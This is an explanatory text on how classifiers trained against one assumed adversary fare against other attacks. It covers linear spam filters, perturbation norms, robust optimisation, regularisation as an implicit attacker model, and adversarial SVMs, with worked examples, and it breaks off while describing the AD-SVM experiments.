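# How classifiers trained against one assumed adversary generalise to other attacks

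## Classifiers, attackers and what training assumes

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email, malicious and harmless files, or kinds of object in photographs. In many applications, someone who profits from a wrong label can alter an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it. This is called an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead corrupts the training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a defence against one need not help against the other.

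Developers can harden a classifier against evasion by training it against an assumed attacker who can change certain things about an input, by a certain amount, with a certain skill. If real attackers differ from the assumed one, the protection may shrink or vanish. Evasion attacks are older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, dates early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013 two other groups independently found an efficient way to compute such attacks against both neural networks and simpler models.

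### A linear spam filter

A spam filter first turns each email into a list of numbers, its features. In the simplest version every word in a dictionary has one feature, which equals 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. Call the whole list x. A linear classifier holds a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words present, and adds a constant b:

g(x) = w·x + b

The classifier labels an email as spam if its score is positive and as legitimate if its score is negative. Demontis, Russu and colleagues give the widely used filter SpamAssassin as an example of this design in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface that divides the space of possible emails in two.

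Suppose a filter scores emails on four words, with weights of +2 for "cheap", +1.5 for "pills", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "invoice", and a bias of b = −0.5. An email that contains "cheap" and "pills" scores 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3, so the filter blocks it.

Training means choosing the weights and the constant. Many boundaries may separate the training emails equally well, and a support vector machine (SVM) picks the one that lies farthest from the nearest training example. That distance is the margin. Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the usual SVM lets some examples violate the margin and charges for each violation. Write y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail. The charge is the hinge loss:

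max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

An email's hinge loss is zero when its score is on the correct side and has an absolute value of at least 1. The spam email above, with its score of 3, therefore has a hinge loss of zero. Otherwise, the loss increases linearly as the score moves towards the wrong side and further into it. The SVM minimises ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the sum of the hinge losses. Smaller weights give a wider margin, and C sets how much margin the SVM will give up to reduce violations.

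### What evasion does to the usual assumption

The spammer now misspells "cheap" as "che4p", an example from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014). The filter no longer matches the word, so the score drops to 1, which still counts as spam. The spammer then adds the word "meeting". The score falls to −1, the hinge loss rises to 2, and the advertisement reaches the inbox with its message intact.

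Learning methods such as the SVM assume that the training data and the data the classifier is later used on come from the same distribution, an assumption Biggio and colleagues call stationarity. The usual test of a classifier, on examples held out from training, relies on the same assumption. A spammer deliberately violates it in the way that most harms the filter's performance.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) reports an experiment on 20,000 real emails from a public collection, half for training and half for testing. It compared eight linear filters, which were SVMs and logistic regression models (another way of fitting a linear score) with dictionaries of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated attacker knew every weight and used the best attack against a linear score, which is to go through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, removing those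 that point to spam and inserting those that point to legitimate mail, until the permitted number of changes runs out. After 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter, every spam email in the test passed as legitimate. The eight filters performed almost identically without an attack, so ordinary testing could not have revealed that they would decline at very different rates under attack. Logistic regression with 20,000 words held out best.

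A defender can wait for such attacks and retrain the filter to treat "che4p" as a spam word too, but the spammer then switches to another spelling. Biggio and colleagues call this cycle a reactive arms race and recommend anticipating the attacker by simulating attacks before deploying the filter. For example, Zhou and colleagues' 2012 adversarial support vector machine (AD-SVM) builds an assumed attack into the hinge loss. To anticipate an attacker, however, the defender has to settle on a specific description of one.

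### Threat models and perturbation sets

That description is the threat model, the defender's statement of what an attacker may do to an input. It typically covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. If the defender states no limits, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, and an attacker can defeat any defence by replacing the input altogether.

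In the spam experiment, the attacker wanted to get as much spam through as possible, had complete knowledge, and could change up to a set number of words in each spam email, but did not alter legitimate mail. Assuming complete knowledge, though it sounds pessimistic, means the defence does not depend on a secret that may leak.

Mathematical work often reduces the threat model to the attacker's capability alone. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) define the threat model as a rule N that assigns to each input x a set N(x) of inputs the attacker may substitute for x. This set, called the perturbation set, always includes x because the attacker may do nothing. It usually contains every input within a certain distance of x, and that distance is the attacker's budget, usually written ε.

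Distance needs a measure, and three are common. For a change δ, the list of differences between the altered and the original features:

- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single absolute difference.

When features are either 0 or 1, the ℓ1 norm of a change is the number of words changed. Demontis and colleagues associate the ℓ1 norm with sparse attacks, which alter a few features, and the ℓ2 norm with dense attacks, which alter many features slightly.

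The table shows why the choice matters. It compares two changes to an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the budgets that *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) used in its tests on that collection. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 |
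| One pixel changes by 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 |

Neither the ℓ∞ set nor the ℓ1 set contains the other, because the faint change to every pixel fits only the ℓ∞ budget, while the single bright dot exceeds only that budget.

A perturbation set can have a shape other than a ball around the input. Biggio and colleagues explain that an attacker can easily insert new objects into a PDF file but can hardly remove old ones without corrupting it, so the keyword counts that a malware detector reads can go up but not down. Even when the attacker could only add keywords, adding 5 to 10 almost always got a malicious PDF past a linear SVM. For images, norms at best approximate what people notice, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 change that nobody would see.

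### Risk and accuracy under attack

The ordinary risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on a fresh example with input x and label y. Adversarial risk replaces each input with the worst one in its perturbation set:

R(f, N) = E[ max of loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in N(x) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained neural networks to minimise the worst-case loss over a set of permitted changes to the input. A low worst-case loss guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds, whatever method produced it, but the guarantee does not cover changes outside that set.

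Experiments usually report accuracies rather than losses. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. The true robust accuracy would count only inputs labelled correctly under every change in the perturbation set, but nobody can try them all on a large network. Testers instead search for harmful changes and can miss some, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, makes this explicit.

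Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every attack on a stated list. One MNIST network in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* had a clean accuracy of 99.1% and a robust accuracy of 90.3% against ℓ∞ attacks, but it scored 13.6% against ℓ2 attacks, 4.2% against ℓ1 attacks and 3.7% against all three together. Another network had more even scores of 51.0%, 61.9% and 52.6% against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Its union accuracy was 42.1%, lower than any of the three, because different attacks succeeded on different images. An average over attacks would not have shown this. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prefer the union as a measure of security because an attacker can pick whichever attack works on a given input.

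### When preparation carries over

Two threat models are now in play. The source threat model S is the one the defender used in training, and the target threat model T is the one the real attacker follows. Suppose that T lies inside S, meaning that T(x) is a subset of S(x) for every input x. Then, for any classifier f:

max of loss over T(x) ≤ max of loss over S(x), for every x and y

R(f, T) ≤ R(f, S), on averaging over x and y

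The first line holds because enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum, and the second because averaging preserves the inequality. A classifier with low risk against S therefore also has low risk against any attacker limited to a subset of S. R(f, S) is the true worst-case risk on fresh data. An estimate from an imperfect search, or from the training examples alone, may be too low, and then the upper bound it gives on the weaker attacker's risk is too low as well.

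If T allows changes that S does not, the first step of the argument no longer holds. In the four-word filter, suppose S permits one changed word and T permits two. For the email with "cheap" and "pills", one change can lower the score only to 1, so the worst hinge loss under S is zero. With two changes, an attacker can drop "cheap" and add "meeting", which lowers the score to −1 and gives a worst hinge loss of 2 under T. Zero loss under S therefore does not guarantee a low loss under T.

 

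Dai and colleagues bound the gap between the two risks, but the bound also requires information about how much the model's internal features vary under attack.

Some researchers reserve the word "unforeseen" for a target threat model that strictly contains the source. Others use it for any attack absent from training. An intermediate definition fits the guarantee best, in which an attack is unforeseen if the source threat model does not cover it, whether or not the attack is stronger overall. A one-pixel bright dot on a digit is unforeseen to a defender who prepared for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, even though it leaves the other 783 pixels untouched.

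Preparing for every attack can still make a classifier less useful. The inequality compares two attackers facing the same classifier, so it does not show whether a classifier trained for a milder attacker might have made fewer mistakes. If a defender assumes that the spammer can change every word in the dictionary, any spam email can take on the features of any email the filter accepts. The only filter that stops all such spam is then one that rejects all mail, which has zero adversarial risk on spam but is useless. Milder forms of this problem are common. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks repeatedly updated to target its current state, usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

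### Four ways to be wrong about the attacker

A real attack can differ from the assumed one in its search method, severity and type, and in whether the attacker can carry it out on a real object.

A perturbation set defines the permitted changes but not how an attacker will search for them. Training has to use a particular search, usually one that follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If that search misses the worst changes, another search can find them in the same set. The containment guarantee still holds, but the risk under S was already high and had not been measured. One cause is gradient masking, where the model gives gradient-based attacks no useful direction and so appears robust. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that passed weak tests and failed stronger ones, including 13 that a single study circumvented.

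Severity is the size of the perturbation budget, ε. For a given norm, the set of perturbations allowed at a smaller ε lies inside the set allowed at a larger one, so low risk at one ε implies low risk at every smaller ε but not at larger ones. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) observes that the level is often unknown or shifting in practice. In its tests on small colour photographs, the performance of networks trained at one level degraded substantially at others.

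With a different type of attack, the sets may overlap only partly or hardly at all. Tramèr and Boneh note that training against one type has sometimes made models more vulnerable to another. Similarly, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training text-scoring models against the usual gradient-guided attacks did not reliably protect them from attackers who inserted extra content.

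The last difference is in what the attacker changes. A feature-space attack directly changes the numbers a classifier reads, while a realisable attack changes the real object, such as a file, and must preserve its harmful function. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested one of each on a Windows malware detector. The feature-space attack followed gradients within an ℓ∞ budget and evaded the undefended detector every time. The realisable attack, MalGuise, rerouted function calls in working programs through added code that does nothing, and succeeded 13% of the time. Training against each attack cut that attack's success rate, to as little as 3.2% for the feature-space attack and 5.1% for MalGuise, but didn't help against the other. The two attacks also differed in search method and in knowledge of the detector, so the experiment can't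 attribute this failure to the constraints of real files alone.

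## Training for the worst case by robust optimisation

Once a defender has chosen a perturbation set N(x), training has to take it into account. One way is robust optimisation, which Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in their book *Robust Optimization*, describe as a methodology for optimisation problems with uncertain data. It assumes that the true data lie somewhere in a known set, and it picks the decision whose worst outcome over that set is least bad. For a classifier, the uncertain data are the inputs and the decision is the choice of weights. With one term for each training example i, the problem is:

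min over w and b of Σᵢ [ max of loss(g(x′), yᵢ) over all x′ in N(xᵢ) ]

The inner maximum represents an attacker who knows the weights and makes the most damaging permitted change to each example. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses the weights anticipating this attack. The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, but it is hard for most classifiers, so training uses an approximate search.

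### The worst change to a linear score

Suppose the attacker can make any change δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. Because the classifier is linear, the change adds w·δ to the score:

y·g(x + δ) = y·g(x) + y·(w·δ)

The hinge loss never decreases when y·g falls, so the most damaging change δ is the one that makes y·(w·δ) as negative as possible. Its form depends on the norm that limits δ.

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move every feature by up to ε. Moving each one against its weight costs the defender ε|wⱼ| per feature, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
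- Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker has a total of ε to divide among the features. A unit of change spent on feature j lowers the score by |wⱼ|, so the best plan is to spend everything on the feature with the largest absolute weight.
- Under an ℓ2 budget, the best direction is straight against the weights, at right angles to the decision boundary. The score falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w.

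In each case the loss of score is ε times another norm of the weights, called the dual norm. It is defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1, and written ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Substituting the worst change into the hinge loss gives:

worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖q)

The formula no longer depends on the attacker's choice of perturbation. It is the ordinary hinge loss with the score reduced by ε‖w‖q, and it is still convex in the weights, so training can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse local minimum.

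Take a classifier with weights w = (2, 1) and no constant, and an input x = (1, 1) with label +1. Its score is 3. With ε = 0.5, the three attackers do the following:

| Budget | Worst change | Dual norm of w | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.5, −0.5) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.45, −0.22) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1.88 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 |

All three scores stay above 1, so the worst-case loss is zero. At ε = 1, the scores drop to 0 for the ℓ∞ attacker, 0.76 for the ℓ2 attacker and 1 for the ℓ1 attacker, and the losses become 1, 0.24 and 0. The ℓ∞ attacker does the most harm because, at equal ε, the ℓ∞ set contains the ℓ2 set, which contains the ℓ1 set.

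By the same reasoning, the smallest budget that brings an input x to the boundary is |g(x)| / ‖w‖q. Su, Li and Cui (2022) prove the ℓ2 case in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*. In the example, the smallest budget is 1.34 under ℓ2, 1 under ℓ∞ and 1.5 under ℓ1. They also show that an attacker gains little from tailoring the change to each input, because all inputs that the classifier labels positive have the same worst direction and one fixed shift works for all of them. But a single shift applied to both classes can fool only one, because a shift that lowers the scores of positive inputs also moves negative inputs further from the boundary.

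### The assumed norm decides which weights training avoids

Since the penalty is a norm of the weights, the defender's choice of attack norm determines which weights are penalised most. Consider an input x = (2, 1) with label +1 and two classifiers with weights (1.5, 0) and (1, 1). Both give it a score of 3. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, the scores fall to 2.25 and 2, so the first classifier, which relies on a single feature, is safer. Under an ℓ1 attack with the same ε, they fall to 2.25 and 2.5, so the second, which spreads its weight across both features, is safer.

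Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours a few large weights, because the attacker can exploit every non-zero weight. Training against ℓ1 attacks favours many small weights, so that changing any single feature has little effect.

The difference grows with the number of features. If a filter gives each of 10,000 words a weight of 0.01, an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower its score by only 0.001, but an ℓ∞ attacker with the same budget can lower it by 10. If the filter instead gives one word a weight of 1 and the rest zero, either attacker can lower the score by 0.1. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1, so an ℓ2 penalty does not distinguish between them.

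If the real attacker follows a different norm from the one assumed in training, a defender can use the formula to calculate the exact fall in score by putting the weights into the dual of the attacker's norm. Going from an ℓ1 to an ℓ∞ attacker at the same ε can multiply that fall by up to the number of features, which is 784 for a 784-pixel image of a digit. A defender can train against both attackers but may have to compromise, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, the two kinds of protection conflict.

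### Regularisation as a hidden assumption about the attacker

The ordinary SVM also penalises the size of the weights. The usual explanation is that this limits the complexity of the classifier and so prevents it from fitting accidents of the training data, a practice known as regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty is also equivalent to assuming a particular attacker. That attacker has one budget c for the whole training set of m examples, to divide among them at will:

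‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c

If no linear boundary separates the two classes in the training data, minimising the worst total hinge loss under this constraint is the same problem as minimising

c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ))

where ‖w‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the changes. The standard SVM squares the norm of the weights, but this only changes the value of the trade-off constant that gives the same solution.

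In the proof, one unit of change can add at most ‖w‖* to the total loss, so the attacker's whole budget can add at most c‖w‖*. The attacker can reach that maximum by using the whole budget on one example that is already on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises linearly. Data that cannot be separated always contain such an example, whatever the weights. If the data can be separated, the attacker may have to use part of the budget to move an example to the point where its loss begins to rise, and the penalty then overstates the damage.

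The result is the same if the attacker may alter only one example, of the attacker's own choosing, by up to c. An ordinary SVM is therefore trained as if against someone who can tamper with one email in the collection. A real spammer can rewrite every spam email sent, and the matching assumption is a separate budget ε for each example. The training loss is then

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*)

Here the penalty sits inside each hinge loss. An example far on the correct side adds nothing, since the attacker cannot push it far enough to matter, while each vulnerable example adds its own share. (If only spammers attack, the extra term belongs in the losses of the spam examples alone.)

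The two assumptions can allow very different amounts of total change. With 10,000 training emails and a budget of 0.5 for each, the changes can add up to 5,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) note that replacing a shared budget c with the smallest set of separate budgets that contains it permits a total change of mc across m training examples, and can raise the penalty on the weights by a factor of m. They consider separate budgets too conservative, and cite earlier experiments with neutral noise in which regularised classifiers often did better than classifiers trained with separate budgets. This argument is good for noise, which rarely hits every example in the worst way at once, but weaker for evasion, where the attacker aims for exactly that.

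A regularised SVM can still offer some protection against separate attacks. Adding ε‖w‖* inside a hinge loss raises it by at most ε‖w‖*, so the worst-case total loss is at most the ordinary total loss plus mε‖w‖*. An SVM with c = mε minimises this upper bound. The bound is loose when most examples lie well away from the boundary, because it adds ε‖w‖* for each of them even though attacks on them would fail.

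The equivalence also requires the set of possible changes to a single example to be bounded and symmetric, meaning that for any harmful change, an equally large change in the opposite direction is also possible. This condition fails when an attacker can only add objects to a malicious PDF. A set that meets the condition can have many shapes, and Xu and colleagues point out that using the standard penalty amounts to assuming a sphere. They give the example of photographs taken under varying light, where each pixel may change a lot but all the pixels change by nearly the same amount. If they change by exactly the same amount, the penalty depends only on the sum of the weights. Training then pushes that sum towards zero, so the classifier responds to contrasts between pixels and ignores overall brightness. This gives no protection against an attacker who brightens some pixels and darkens others.

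SVMs can draw curved boundaries by applying a linear classifier to features transformed by a function called a kernel. The equivalence also holds for changes to the transformed features, again if the data cannot be separated there. Some widely used kernels always make the data separable, and the penalty is then only an upper bound. An attacker changes the original input, however, and it is less certain that robustness to changes in the transformed features carries over to changes in the input. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013), in a comment on the paper, gave a counterexample to a theorem that directly related the two. *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extended the analysis to SVMs that predict structured outputs, such as a set of linked labels. The robust version outperformed the ordinary one on real data when the test distribution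 had drifted from the training distribution.

### Intervals around each feature

Researchers had built other kinds of uncertainty into classifiers before the equivalence was known. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis proposed a classifier for interval data in 2003. According to Santosa's *Learning from Data with Uncertainty* (2005), each training example is known only to lie within a given box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and training minimises the worst loss over all points in the boxes.

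If feature j can move by up to rⱼ in either direction, the worst-case score falls by the sum of rⱼ|wⱼ|. This is the ℓ∞ penalty derived above when all the intervals are equal. When they differ, the sum penalises weight on features with wide intervals more heavily, so training relies more on features with narrow ones.

That is sensible if the intervals describe measurement error, but an attacker may change precisely the features that the defender measured well. In the classifier with weights (2, 1), suppose the first feature of x = (1, 1) can move by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. The worst score within these intervals is 3 − 0.2 − 0.9 = 1.9. An attacker who leaves the second feature alone and lowers the first by 0.6 reduces the score to 1.8. Any change that takes even one feature outside its interval is an unforeseen attack.

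### Deleted features

A more natural attack on text is to remove a feature, as the misspelling "che4p" does to the feature for "cheap". In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers against an attacker who can zero out up to K features of each input, and these features can differ between inputs.

Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the score for the correct class, so the worst attack deletes the K features with the largest contributions. In the four-word filter from the previous section, the email with "cheap" and "pills" scores 3. If K = 1, the attacker deletes "cheap", the score drops to 1 and the hinge loss remains zero. If K = 2, the attacker deletes both words, the score drops to −0.5 and the loss is 1.5. Training against such attacks discourages the classifier from relying on any small group of features. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010)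 describes the resulting classifiers as more balanced.

Globerson and Roweis show that allowing fractional deletions does not change the worst case, so the inner maximum over choices of K features can be solved as a linear programme instead of a combinatorial problem. They replace this maximum with an equivalent minimum, which turns training into a single quadratic programme. The programme has a set of variables for every feature of every training example, which limited it in practice to about a thousand examples with a thousand features. They also considered deleting the same K features from all inputs, as when a sensor fails. This attacker is weaker, but the training problem is harder because the choice of features no longer splits into a separate problem for each example.

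In their main image experiment, they trained classifiers on 12 pairs of easily confused MNIST digits, with only 50 images of each digit, and then removed up to 150 random pixels from the test images. The new method's error rose more slowly than an ordinary SVM's. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the new method had lower error than the SVM even with no words deleted. On a second collection, one researcher's mail, it did better for up to 20 deleted words out of 185, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

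These tests provide little evidence about unexpected attacks, because Globerson and Roweis chose K for each level of deletion using extra images with the same number of missing pixels as the test images. The best K also differed from the true number of deletions. With 50 pixels missing, performance at telling 4s from 7s improved only up to K = 25. Random deletions do less damage than the worst ones, so preparing for 25 of the worst was enough. A defender who prepares for a worst-case attack of the same size as the expected random one may therefore lose accuracy without any benefit.

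The deletion model does not cover insertion. Deleting "cheap" and adding "meeting", as the spammer did earlier, lowers the score to −1, while no two deletions can bring it below −0.5. For a spam email that does not contain "meeting", the worst-case loss under deletion does not depend on how negative that word's weight is. The model also excludes an attacker who replaces a value with something other than zero, for example by painting bright dots on a dark image. The AD-SVM's free-range and restrained attack models, by contrast, let feature values increase or decrease.

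### Known means and covariances

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, treat the distribution of the data as uncertain and set no limit on how far any one input can move. They assume that the defender knows only each class's mean and covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Training minimises the largest probability of misclassification that any distributions with those means and covariances could produce.

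For a linear classifier, this probability follows from a classical result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Let a class have an average score of t on the correct side of the boundary and a standard deviation of σ. The largest possible share of examples at or beyond the boundary is:

σ² / (σ² + t²)

If spam has an average score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the worst-case share of misclassified spam is 20%. This happens when a fifth of the spam emails score exactly on the boundary and the rest score 3.75. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 2% would be misclassified. To reduce the worst case, training selects weights that put the average far from the boundary relative to the spread, and so avoids putting weight on combinations of features that vary a lot within a class.

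This set neither contains the norm-based sets nor lies inside them. It allows a few inputs to change drastically if others compensate, but it excludes even a small change that moves the average. Suppose that none of the spam contained "meeting" and the spammer now adds it to every email. Every score falls by 2, so the average drops to 1 while the standard deviation stays at 1.5. The worst-case share rises from 20% to 69%, and the guarantee that the defender computed from the old data no longer applies. The defender could hardly have seen this weakness in the training spam, because a word that never occurs there adds nothing to the spread of the spam scores, however large its weight.

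According to Santosa, a robust version allows the mean and covariance to lie anywhere in a specified set. It can tolerate a shift in the mean if the set is large enough, but to choose the set's size, the defender must still decide how far an attacker can move the data.

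## Adversarial support vector machines

The interval, deletion and covariance models let examples of either class change. In spam filtering, however, only the spammer has a reason to disguise messages. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) therefore train a linear adversarial support vector machine (AD-SVM) against an attacker who adds a displacement δ to each malicious example but cannot change innocuous ones. They note that a defender can relax this restriction where attackers can alter innocuous data too.

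If only one class can move, the SVM's boundary shifts towards the other class. Suppose a single feature equals 0 for innocuous inputs and 4 for malicious ones, so an ordinary SVM puts its boundary at 2. If every example can move by 1 in either direction, the nearest points are at 1 and 3 and the boundary stays at 2. If only the malicious examples can move, by up to 2, they can reach 2 and the best boundary is at 1. The classifier then catches an attacker who moves to 2, but it raises a false alarm about any innocuous input above 1. Kantarcioglu and Xi plot this effect on artificial data in *Adversarial Data Mining*, a survey of their own work. Before any attack, AD-SVM already misclassified a few good objects. After the attack, the ordinary SVM missed many bad objects, while AD-SVM blocked most of them.

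The defender still has to decide how far malicious examples can move. Disguise usually reduces what the attacker gains. For example, a thief who spends as modestly as the owner of a stolen credit card is harder to detect but makes less money. AD-SVM represents this loss as a hard limit on movement and does not model the attacker's profits. Kantarcioglu and Xi point out that this amounts to assuming that, within the limit, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Zhou and colleagues propose two such limits, the free-range and restrained attack models.

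### The free-range attack

A free-range attacker can move each feature in either direction, by up to a fixed fraction of the distance to the end of its range. If feature j has lowest value lⱼ and highest value hⱼ, the limits are:

Cf(lⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ Cf(hⱼ − xⱼ)

The parameter Cf runs from 0, which allows no attack, to 1, which lets the attacker put the example anywhere in the range. For a feature with a range of 0 to 5 and a current value of 2, Cf = 0.5 allows any shift from −1 to 1.5.

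In the four-word spam filter, each feature lies between 0 and 1. With Cf = 0.5, the attacker can lower "cheap" and "pills" from 1 to 0.5 and raise "meeting" and "invoice" from 0 to 0.5. The score falls from 3 to −0.25, so the email passes. A real email cannot contain half a word, so here the model is slightly inaccurate about what a spammer can do.

Extreme values in the data can make the range very wide. Spambase, one of the email collections used in the AD-SVM experiments, has a feature for the total length of runs of capital letters, and the research group SCI2S lists its range as 1 to 15,841. If a defender uses the full range with Cf = 0.5, the assumed attacker can raise an email's total from 100 to 7,970. Zhou and colleagues suggest cutting off extreme values, for example at the 1% and 99% points of a normal distribution.

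The width of the range matters most for features that indicate a legitimate email. If a word has a positive weight and its lowest possible frequency is zero, the attacker can remove only a fraction Cf of what the word adds to the spam score. The attacker can do far more damage with a negatively weighted word, by raising its frequency towards the highest value in the data. Training therefore avoids large negative weights on features with long upper tails, which a spammer could exploit by padding an email with words common in legitimate messages.

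### The restrained attack

A restrained attacker moves towards a target z that resembles innocuous data, and cannot always get there. The target can be the average of the innocuous examples (the centroid), one of those examples, or an artificial point drawn from an estimate of their distribution. A poorly informed attacker might only guess at it. The limits for feature j are:

0 ≤ (zⱼ − xⱼ)δⱼ ≤ Cξ(1 − Cδ|zⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |zⱼ|))(zⱼ − xⱼ)²

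The left-hand inequality keeps the movement pointed at the target. Dividing the right-hand one by (zⱼ − xⱼ)² shows that the attacker can cover at most this share of the distance:

Cξ(1 − Cδ|zⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |zⱼ|))

Both parameters lie between 0 and 1, and the attack gets weaker as Cδ increases and stronger as Cξ increases. With x = 2, z = 1, Cξ = 1 and Cδ = 0.5, the share is 1 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.833, so the attacker can move the feature by up to 0.833 towards the target. If x is 10 instead, the share falls to 0.59, but the distance is now nine units, so the attacker can move the feature by up to 5.3. The share therefore shrinks with distance but the displacement does not, although Zhou and colleagues describe the displacement as shrinking.

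Cξ is intended for data in which the two classes lie close together. In such data, a small change may be enough to cross the boundary, and even Cδ = 1 can allow more movement than an attacker needs.

The formula depends on where a feature's zero point lies, which has nothing to do with the attacker. Adding 10 to both values in the example leaves the distance unchanged but raises the permitted share from 83% to 98%. When x and z have opposite signs, or when one of them is zero, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the share is Cξ(1 − Cδ). If Cδ = 1, the attacker then cannot change the feature. In a filter whose features are all 0 or 1, this setting rules out every change, including the spammer's addition of "meeting".

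Each model can allow changes that the other forbids. If x = 2, z = 0, Cξ = 1 and Cδ = 0.1, the restrained attacker can lower the feature by 1.8, while the free-range attacker in the earlier example can lower it by only 1 but can also raise it.

### Turning the attack into one convex programme

As with intervals, the worst change for fixed weights moves each feature to whichever of its limits lowers the score most. Under the free-range model, a feature with a positive weight moves down, which lowers the score by Cf·wⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ), and one with a negative weight moves up, which lowers it by Cf·|wⱼ|(hⱼ − xⱼ).

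Training has to choose the weights as well, so Zhou and colleagues, like Globerson and Roweis, replace the inner maximum with an equivalent minimum, known as its dual. The dual uses two non-negative numbers per feature, uⱼ and vⱼ, whose difference must equal the weight wⱼ, and it minimises the sum of:

Cf[uⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ) + vⱼ(hⱼ − xⱼ)]

If the feature with range 0 to 5, value 2 and Cf = 0.5 has a weight of 2, the attacker's best move is to lower the value by 1, which reduces the defender's score by 2 points. In the dual, u − v must equal 2 and the damage is estimated as u + 1.5v. The pair u = 3, v = 1 gives 4.5, which overstates the damage. The lowest estimate comes from u = 2, v = 0 and is exactly 2, so no permitted pair can understate the damage.

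Because the dual is itself a minimisation, it merges with the defender's. The whole training problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

over w, b, ξ, t, u and v, subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + tᵢ
- tᵢ ≥ Cf Σⱼ [uᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − lⱼ) + vᵢⱼ(hⱼ − xᵢⱼ)]
- uᵢ − vᵢ = w for malicious examples and 0 for innocuous ones, with uᵢ, vᵢ ≥ 0.

Here tᵢ is the damage to example i and ξᵢ is its worst-case hinge loss. The constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, so the programme is convex and a solver can find the best solution. The restrained version has the same structure with different limits.

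Zhou and colleagues make no specific assumption about what the attacker knows, but their training, like other robust optimisation, prepares the classifier for an attacker who knows its weights.

### The tests

The experiments used a simulated attack that deliberately follows neither model. It moves each malicious test example x part of the way towards an innocuous test example x⁻, chosen at random:

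δ = λ(x⁻ − x)

The strength λ runs from 0 to 1. In training, the restrained model's target was the centroid of the innocuous data, though randomly chosen innocuous targets gave similar results.

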